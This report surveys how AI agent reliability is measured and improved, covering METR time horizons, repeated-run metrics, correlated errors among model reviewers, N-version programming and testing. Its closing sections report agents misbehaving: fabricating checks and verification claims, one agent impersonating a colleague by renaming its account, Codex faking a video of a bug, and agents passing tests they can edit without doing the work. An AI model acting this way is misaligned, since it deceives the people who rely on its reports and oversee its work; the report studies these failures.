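METR researchers disputed this in the replies, arguing that their curve is fitted to every run on every task, so its slope already reflects the spread in difficulty and the result should be close to the marginal horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons for recent leading models about twice as *long* as METR's. The statistician's best guess was that Moss's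 results differed because Moss had included tasks whose lengths were only estimates, so errors in those estimates looked like differences in difficulty.

So two careful analyses of much the same data, with the same definition of success, produced very different estimates at 80% reliability. One was about a tenth of METR's figure and the other about double it, even though agents at that level still fail often enough to provide plenty of evidence.

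### Where length stops predicting difficulty

All three conversions also assume that an agent becomes more reliable in a regular way as tasks get shorter. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with item-response theory, the statistics examiners use to score tests. It estimates a difficulty for every task and an ability for every AI system from the pattern of successes and failures. METR's curve in effect makes difficulty rise by the same amount each time task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, and used the same spline for all 26 systems.

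The spline was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks of different lengths are about equally hard for AI systems. The researchers' two models predicted results on held-out groups of task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve did, on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It was largest for older systems with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the curves nearly coincided.

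The flat stretch hardly affects today's 50% horizons, which lie well above it, but a 99% horizon could easily fall inside it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 98.9% of 30-minute tasks. If difficulty barely changes below that length, the agent may reach 99% only on tasks of 2 minutes or less. A tiny improvement in its success rate could then raise its 99% horizon fifteenfold, from 2 minutes to 30.

The flat stretch may be specific to METR's tasks rather than true of software work in general. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect a regular relationship beyond the longest current tasks, and a future test set with longer tasks could have its own flat or steep stretches.

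### What 50% results imply about several nines

It is easier to infer how fast high-reliability horizons grow than how long they are. If the curve keeps the same shape from one generation of models to the next, all of an agent's horizons grow by the same factor, whichever curve is right. Hamilton found no trend in *k*, and METR's shared-slope curve successfully predicted hidden results, both of which support the idea that the shape stays the same. It is therefore reasonable for METR to expect the 99% horizon to follow much the same trend as the 50% horizon, though the evidence comes from lower success rates.

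A systematic error in the human times would also barely change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

The length is much less certain. For Opus 4.6, the curves that allow for a falling failure rate give a 99% horizon anywhere from 7 seconds to about 2 minutes. The constant-rate figure of 10 minutes is probably too long. All these figures apply to a task drawn at random from METR's collection, including any that are broken or that the agent can never do. The agent could still be 99% reliable on much longer tasks of a kind that suits it.

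METR's repeated runs are too few to confirm such reliability, however. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would still have a 53% chance of succeeding six times out of six. GPT-5 may therefore fail once in ten or twenty attempts at some of the tasks it solved in every run.

More measurements at 50% success would not help much to tell the competing curves apart, because the curves already agree there. That takes many easy tasks on which agents almost never fail. Hamilton estimates that at failure rates around 0.01%, it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent, compared with the 228 in METR's test set.

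## How reliable agents are now, and how that is measured

In November 2026, METR updated its time-horizon measurements with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that would take people far longer than its older ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

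Training probably explains much of this gap. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for correct results. This works well when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Time horizons for software therefore describe the kind of work agents do best.

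METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task about training a small language model faster, and on what it learned from Anthropic through a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. This comparison with an earlier Anthropic model doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 fails.

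### Faster growth and a shortage of long tasks

METR's original study found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the figures that METR revised in January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year. Over two years, horizons would become 100 times as long at the tenfold rate and 64 times as long at the eightfold rate. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Presumably, developers can multiply that spending quickly only while it is small.

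*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that soon looked too low. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In February, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. Cotra then guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check.

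METR's older test set was already running short of tasks that were hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an expanded set, and the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is close to or beyond the length of those tasks, and small changes in the results can change the estimate a lot.

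The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Few tasks in the set were that long, and METR had often estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

Other figures for the second half of 2026 are estimated indirectly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a general index of benchmark scores to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam contrasted this with far shorter horizons on OpenAI's and Google's own work.

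### Uncertainty in the human times

METR's procedure treats the time each task takes a human as exact, although these times are rough. When ErnestScribbler accounted for their uncertainty in the robustness check of November 2026, the confidence intervals on the time horizons widened by only 14%. Most of the uncertainty in the horizons must therefore have come from other sources, such as the shortage of long tasks.

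Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's task lengths leave out, had a larger effect. When ErnestScribbler did this, horizons rose by 28–47%, so a published horizon of 12 hours would become roughly 15 to 18 hours.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one further bias and asked METR for the data needed. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, the measured times for those tasks are shorter than the contractors who did the easy tasks would have needed. Recent models' horizons depend on the hard tasks, so their horizons would then be longer than METR reports, and the doubling time would be shorter.

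These corrections are small compared with the effect of the choice of curve, which changed the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of almost 90. Better human timings would make the 50% figure more accurate but not settle how reliable agents are on short tasks.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers can measure reliability more directly by having an agent repeat the same task. They use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt, its pass@5 is 99.97% and its pass^5 is 33%.

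Pass@k suits work in which someone can recognize a correct result and discard the rest. Pass^k matters more when an agent does the same job every day and nobody checks the results.

Agents with the same success rate on single attempts can differ in pass^k. Suppose an agent gets 97% of its attempts right across a large set of easy tasks. If it always fails the same 3% of tasks, its pass^5 is also 97%. If it instead has a 3% chance of failing each attempt at every task, its pass^5 is only 86%.

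Khanal and colleagues recount that on a set of retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but passed only 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have passed only 2% of them all eight times. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, like the agents in METR's data.

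Cotra gives a similar count for long software tasks. METR estimated that 19 of the tasks in its set would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. It would therefore have been useful on about three quarters of these tasks to someone who could try repeatedly and recognize a good result, but on only about a fifth to someone who needed it to work every time.

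### Princeton's reliability measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 τ-bench tasks in which they handled requests from simulated airline customers. Neither set tests software engineering, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

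The researchers used twelve metrics, grouped under four properties.

| Property | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in other runs |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
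| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Stated confidence matched success rates better in recent models |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Their main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behavior easier.

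Failure rates may still be falling despite this result, because higher accuracy is by definition a lower failure rate, and the reliability score deliberately leaves accuracy out. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. A third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time, and another third on whether its costs stay the same. A customer who only wants working code may not care about either. Rabanser and colleagues accept that taking the same steps each time may be undesirable in open-ended creative work, though it makes an agent easier to audit.

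The remaining third, outcome consistency, is closer to what such a customer needs. For each task, the researchers take the share of successful runs, *p*, and compute

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

They then average this over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1, because the agent has behaved the same way each time. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower the score. If a new model solves a task four times in five where its predecessor always failed, accuracy on that task rises from 0% to 80%, but consistency falls from 1 to 0.36.

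This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that pattern to larger models having more ways to solve a task, and both explanations could be right. Either way, pass^k is a better guide for someone who needs correct results, because an agent that fails every time scores zero on it.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random. To make runs more consistent, the researchers turned this randomness off wherever a model allowed it. Runs still differed, so turning it off isn't enough to make an agent fully repeatable. The researchers attributed the remaining differences to causes such as rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and changing loads on the provider's servers.

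Good predictions of failure would make an unreliable agent more useful, because a person could review only the doubtful results. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the failures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

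The robustness scores can mislead at high success rates. Each score is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy. If rewording the instructions lowered an agent's accuracy from 99.5% to 98.5%, its score would be a near-perfect 0.99, even though it would fail three times as often. Today's agents differ little on this measure, but it could still hide most of the failures that matter for two or three nines.

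Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary on the study's public results tracker, adds that the same agent can score very differently on reliability across the two task sets. Companies would have to measure reliability on work like their own before relying on a figure.

### Repeated runs on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues ran ten models repeatedly on tasks of different lengths. The 396 tasks cover software, web research and document processing, with 33 for each combination of work type and length. The software tasks range from fixing one function to moving a large program from Python 2 to Python 3. Each model attempted each task three times with an added memory system and three times without, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

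Each task has three to six parts, weighted by importance. In one software task, a program makes too many database queries. An agent earns 25% of the score for finding the cause, 35% for a fix that reduces the queries, 20% for keeping the data intact and 20% for passing the tests. Agents averaged 0.44 on the longest software tasks, and because that score includes partial credit, they completely finished at most 44% of them.

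Some models also moved several places in the ranking between medium and very long tasks, so it is risky to choose an agent for day-long work from its results on ten-minute jobs. The strongest models' success rates varied at least 2.37 times as much among long tasks as among short ones, while the ratio for mid-tier models was at most 1.26. Khanal and colleagues treat the high ratio as a sign of capability, which makes sense because the success rate of a weak model that fails nearly every long task can't vary much.

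They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent loses coherence and starts to loop or contradict what it has already seen. They detected these by a sudden rise in disorder among the agent's last five tool calls. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious plans. The added memory, meant to help agents keep track of long tasks, either lowered the partial-credit score or made no difference for each of the ten models.

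*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that defines task length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, rather than by human time. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several independent tasks into one.

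In one study of more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, performance fell as tasks got longer in all four settings, but the drop came at different lengths. A robot agent might reliably move one colored cube but fail completely at a job with three sequential steps, whereas web agents could handle similar numbers of steps. The number of steps therefore can't be converted into a success rate without knowing the kind of work.

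Wang, Bai and colleagues then had a language model classify the failures. On 40 runs that experts had also labeled, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.61. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting an earlier instruction, came to dominate. Long tasks therefore seem to add kinds of error that rarely show up in short tasks.

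However, some of the lengthened tasks would not count as longer under METR's rule, because they join independent web tasks that a manager could give to different agents. Joining them still tests whether an agent can keep track of several goals.

Comparisons between agents also depend on how the agents are tested. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the choice of judge can each change a ranking. It recommends testing statistically whether one agent is better in general or only on particular tasks.

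### Why nobody publishes a 99.9% horizon

If an agent's true success rate is *s*, its chance of succeeding in all of *n* independent runs is *s*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least *s*, a tester needs enough successful runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln s}$$

| Successful runs without a failure | Success rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
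| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |
| 29,956 | 99.99% |

The first three rows match the numbers of runs per task used by Khanal and colleagues, Rabanser and colleagues, and METR. All three numbers are far too small to show high reliability on a single task.

Demonstrating three nines of reliability takes at least about 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99.9% would pass this test only 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.99% would pass about 74% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the minimum to about 4,700 runs.

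Establishing a 99.9% horizon requires a large sample of different tasks near one particular length. Running the same few tasks thousands of times would not be enough, because agents tend to either always succeed or always fail on a given task, so repeats give little information about performance on other tasks. If each of METR's 228 tasks counts as one observation, even a perfect score would support a success rate of only 98.7%, and those tasks range in length from seconds to many hours.

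Timing four people on each of 3,000 one-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. The same number of eight-hour tasks would take 48 years. Short tasks would take less time, and METR expects that measuring even a 99% horizon would require very short ones, but it notes that these are harder to design and to time reliably.

Faulty tasks are an even bigger obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the models. Their predictability also improved, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

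A much lower rate of faulty tasks would still be too high to measure three nines of reliability. If 1% of 3,000 tasks were impossible to pass, an agent that fails one sound task in a thousand would fail about 33 tasks, 30 of them because they were impossible. Its measured success rate would be 98.9%, short of even two nines.

Reviewers could inspect those 33 failures and remove the broken tasks. But they would also need to check the 2,967 passes for incorrect work that the scoring program had accepted. Three wrong passes would double the agent's true failure rate. METR used estimates that people make mistakes on between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. At that rate, reviewers would misjudge about 15 to 30 of the passes.

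Testers can avoid part of the problem by claiming reliability on only one kind of task. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of a task automatically, for instance by renaming fields or reordering data. A program could produce thousands of data-conversion jobs this way and check every output against a known answer. An agent that passed 3,000 of them would have shown three nines of reliability at converting data files, but not at other software tasks that take people just as long.

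## Catching errors with tests, proofs and several model reviews

An agent that errs once in a hundred steps can still finish a long task if something catches most of its errors before they spoil the result. Software teams already catch errors by testing their code and having colleagues review it. Companies can check an agent's work the same way, with other language models as the reviewers.

### How checking changes the arithmetic

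Suppose the per-step error rate is *e*, and the checks miss a share *u* of the errors. If the agent repairs every error that the checks catch, the remaining error rate is

$$e_{\text{left}} = e \times u$$

If *e* is 1% and *u* is 30%, a single review reduces the error rate to 0.3%. This raises the chance of finishing a 200-step task from 13% to 55%, according to the *p*ⁿ formula.

Adding reviewers would let far fewer errors through if one reviewer's misses were unrelated to another's. If *m* such reviewers each miss a share *u* of errors, the share that all of them miss is *u*ᵐ. Four reviewers that each miss 30% of errors would together miss about 0.8%, which would cut an error rate of 1% to about 0.008%.

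But reviewers tend to miss the same things. An error may be subtle, or the instructions may leave out the fact that would expose it. If every reviewer misses a share *c* of errors, and each independently misses a share *u* of the rest, the share that gets past all of them is

$$c + (1 - c)\,u^{m}$$

| Reviewers | Error rate left if misses are independent | Error rate left if *c* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
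| 1 | 0.30% | 0.34% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 0.008% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 0.00007% | 0.05% |

With *c* at 5%, four reviewers leave seven times as many errors as independent reviewers would. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because the error rate can't fall below 0.05%. Review can cut the error rate by a factor of at most 1/*c*, which is 20 here, so tasks can be at most 20 times as long at the same success rate. Review alone can add two nines only if no more than 1% of errors escape every reviewer.

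### False alarms and failed repairs

Reviewers also flag sound steps. If four reviewers each independently flag 5% of sound steps, about 18.5% of sound steps will get at least one flag. In 10,000 steps with 100 errors, the reviewers would catch about 94 errors (with *c* at 5%) and wrongly flag about 1,840 sound steps, so roughly 19 out of 20 flagged steps would be sound.

False alarms waste time and can also create errors. If the agent tries to fix every flagged step and breaks 1% of the flagged steps that were sound, it adds about 0.18 percentage points to the error rate, three times as much as the errors the reviewers missed.

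Requiring more reviewers to object reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. If the reviewers are independent and the agent acts on an objection only when at least two of the four raise one, false alarms fall from 18.5% to 1.4% of sound steps, while missed errors rise from 0.8% to 8.4% of all errors.

Instructions to a single reviewer involve the same trade-off. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, the speaker said that GPT-5 will list many problems when told to report everything it can find, but more of them will be wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three kinds of prompt and found that prompts that led models to wrongly reject less code also led them to wrongly accept more.

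The formulas also assume that repairs work. If one repair in ten fails and nobody checks the repaired work again, the error rate can't fall below a tenth of its original value, however good the reviewers are. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six ways of checking records that language models had extracted. Voting and self-correction didn't recover any accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Withholding is useful when a missing record is better than a wrong one, but a coding agent that withholds a doubtful step hasn't finished the task.

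### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model is less useful as a check if it often errs where the first one did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

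Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better models make fewer errors and so have fewer in common, but if a larger *share* of their errors is common to all of them, each extra reviewer removes a smaller fraction of the remaining errors. The comparison only covers models from before mid-2025, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

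Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

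where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel.

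Kohli's figures also show what review by such a panel might achieve. An average judge was wrong on about 325 pairs. If the other eight judges had answered the same questions and flagged every answer that any of them disagreed with, they would have missed only 29 of those errors, an elevenfold reduction. But they would also have flagged 57% of the judge's correct answers.

People often disagree about these sentence pairs too, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Errors in code may also be less correlated. Kohli found that the hard pairs accounted for only a small part of the result. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence in another panel, where ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Those judges still shared errors across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

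### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the computer runs every version and uses the output that most of them produce. If the versions fail independently, wrong outputs will rarely outvote a correct one. Airbus used a two-program variant to control the wing slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected itself if the outputs differed.

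Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the classic test of the idea, from 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more.

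Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from California failed all of them too.

Many of the shared mistakes were natural. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the results. Several overlooked that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might still help but that its users shouldn't calculate its reliability as if failures were independent. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

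In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. Over the same number of further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Changing the model, the agent software or the language did not remove the overlap. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

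Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and counted the tests on which the majority was wrong. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million tests, and groups of three averaged 131. If the programs had failed independently, groups would have averaged less than one. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. But more than half of the single programs never failed, so a user who could identify one of them would not have needed to vote.

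It is also hard to show that extremely reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence, because joint failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to count them.

### What model reviewers catch in code

Dong (2026) tested repeated review on short Python functions in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 problems and could see only some of the tests. Of these solutions, 110 passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere then reviewed these defective programs along with 150 correct ones.

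| Reviews | Defective programs caught | Correct programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by one OpenAI model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| 4 by a second OpenAI model, with more reasoning | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| 20 by three groups of reviewers | 48.2% | 36.0% |

The first model caught 10.7% of the defects in a single reading. Eight independent readings at that rate would have caught 60%, twice as many as its eight readings actually caught. Forty readings by six groups of reviewers still missed 32 of the 110 defects. That puts *c* at about 29% for these defects, so no amount of review by these models could have cut their number by much more than a factor of three.

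These defects were unusually hard to find because the visible tests had already caught the easy ones, so the 70% miss rate doesn't apply to errors in general. The result shows that a team can't calculate the combined miss rate of tests and reviewers by measuring each separately and multiplying, because a reviewer that catches most bugs in fresh code may catch few of those that remain after testing.

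Many of the missed defects weren't clearly defects. Two models classified the 32, and both labelled the same 25 as cases where the problem description didn't specify what the program should do in the situation the hidden tests checked. More code reviews wouldn't fix that, but asking the person who wrote the description might.

The reviewer also flagged many more defective programs when Dong added one sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. In a sample of 56, the number it flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25. However, the revised programs passed the hidden tests only slightly more often, and that difference could have been chance.

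Results on larger software are similar. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested reviewers on defects from real open-source projects, and the best systems caught about a third of them. The two general review setups in this test read the code without running it. About 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. A reviewer can therefore seem excellent to people who read its comments while missing most defects.

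Realistic tests matter because artificial ones can be far too easy. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scored five models on F1, which combines the share of defects found with the share of comments that are right. A perfect score is 1. The score was 0.847 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real proposed changes. Combining several models didn't improve the results. The models almost never detected excessive database queries, a kind of fault that shows up quickly when somebody runs the program on realistic data.

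A second review by another company's model may catch more errors than a second review by the same model, but the evidence is thin. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also had to exclude one set of records because their origin was uncertain.

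Anthropic's own results look much better, though on a different measure. In March 2026, Anthropic released a review system that uses a team of agents to examine each proposed code change. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company runs it on nearly all of its own changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The second figure suggests few false alarms, unless engineers ignored bad comments without marking them. Neither figure shows how many bugs the system missed.

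### Errors early in a long run

Reviewing a finished program is easier in one respect than reviewing an agent's whole run, because a mistake during a run may affect everything that follows. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The runs involved research questions, software tools and customer service.

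Twenty models then tried to reproduce the labels. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. Two experts working separately agreed on 89.1% of steps. Both models that Fan and colleagues examined more closely called steps correct too often, which is a serious fault in a reviewer.

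Even so, imperfect reviewers helped choose among several attempts. On GAIA research questions, a majority vote over eight attempts gave the right answer 49.1% of the time. The best model reviewer raised this to 64.2% by judging both the final answer and the steps. A perfect reviewer would have reached 77.4%, because all eight attempts were wrong on the remaining questions.

The first error matters because it often comes long before anything visibly fails. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the harmful error typically occurred 18% of the way through. Of these errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that the agent had never made.

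Agents flagged a problem in some of these runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually they changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Restoring a saved copy from just before the error would have fixed the problem in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

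Wang and colleagues also had the annotating model, Claude, judge which kinds of check could have caught and reached each error.

| Check | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent model that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Rules and success conditions fixed at the start | 67% |
| Comparing the agent's beliefs with the actual files or websites | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that have stalled | 40% |
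| Requiring a source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Tests | 21% |

The figure for tests is low partly because in most of the runs the agents were answering research questions, which often involve no program to test. These shares are also only judgments about what might have worked, because nobody repeated the runs with the checks in place. In most of these runs, an independent reader could have seen the evidence against an error but might still have ignored it, as the agents did.

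Mutual review has done poorly in teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight coding agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but the data provided made it impossible to do both. An agent working alone generally prioritized patients over cost. Teams of the same model did so less often, and with Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent.

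The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and a group chat helped only some models. Each coder kept to its own part, so teams less often ran the complete program on patient data, noticed the harm or tried to fix it. Statistically, those three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap.

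The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. On a second task, a news recommender, the gap was 3 to 17 points and the explanation fitted less well. All the models came from Anthropic. The experiment measured how teams handled conflicting goals, which isn't quite the same as how many mistakes they made. But the same weakness would let ordinary bugs through, since eight reviewers can each correctly approve one part of a program that fails as a whole.

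### Tests and other fixed checks

A test runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. The comparison requires no judgment, and repeating the test usually gives the same outcome. A failed test also gives the agent something specific to fix, as it did in the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

Tests miss errors in anything they don't check. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 13% chance of passing 200 random tests. Of the 48 agent-written programs that passed Ron and colleagues' entry tests, 21 later failed at least once in a million tests. More entry tests would have exposed these programs, and computer time is cheap compared with a skilled reader's time.

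Programmers can also have a computer generate the tests. For the data-conversion script, it might create thousands of random files, convert each one, convert it back, and report any that changed. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes Centaur, a hardware company that worked this way, with almost no hand-written tests and no code review by default. About a thousand machines ran tests constantly for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Luu considers the resulting quality much higher than that of any review-based process. This is one engineer's experience, but Luu adds that others who tried a similar approach with agents immediately found bugs that a model had missed when asked to audit the code.

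A test can pass even when the agent has done damage that the test doesn't check for. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. A test of whether the agent had fetched the code would have failed, but it would not have detected the renamed account. If the agent had found the code some other way, the test would have passed.

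Agents can also fake evidence. Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that introduced a bug and prove it. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried the real program by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to show the bug. An agent that can edit the tests, or choose what they run on, can pass them without doing the work. It is safer to keep some tests where the agent can't see or change them.

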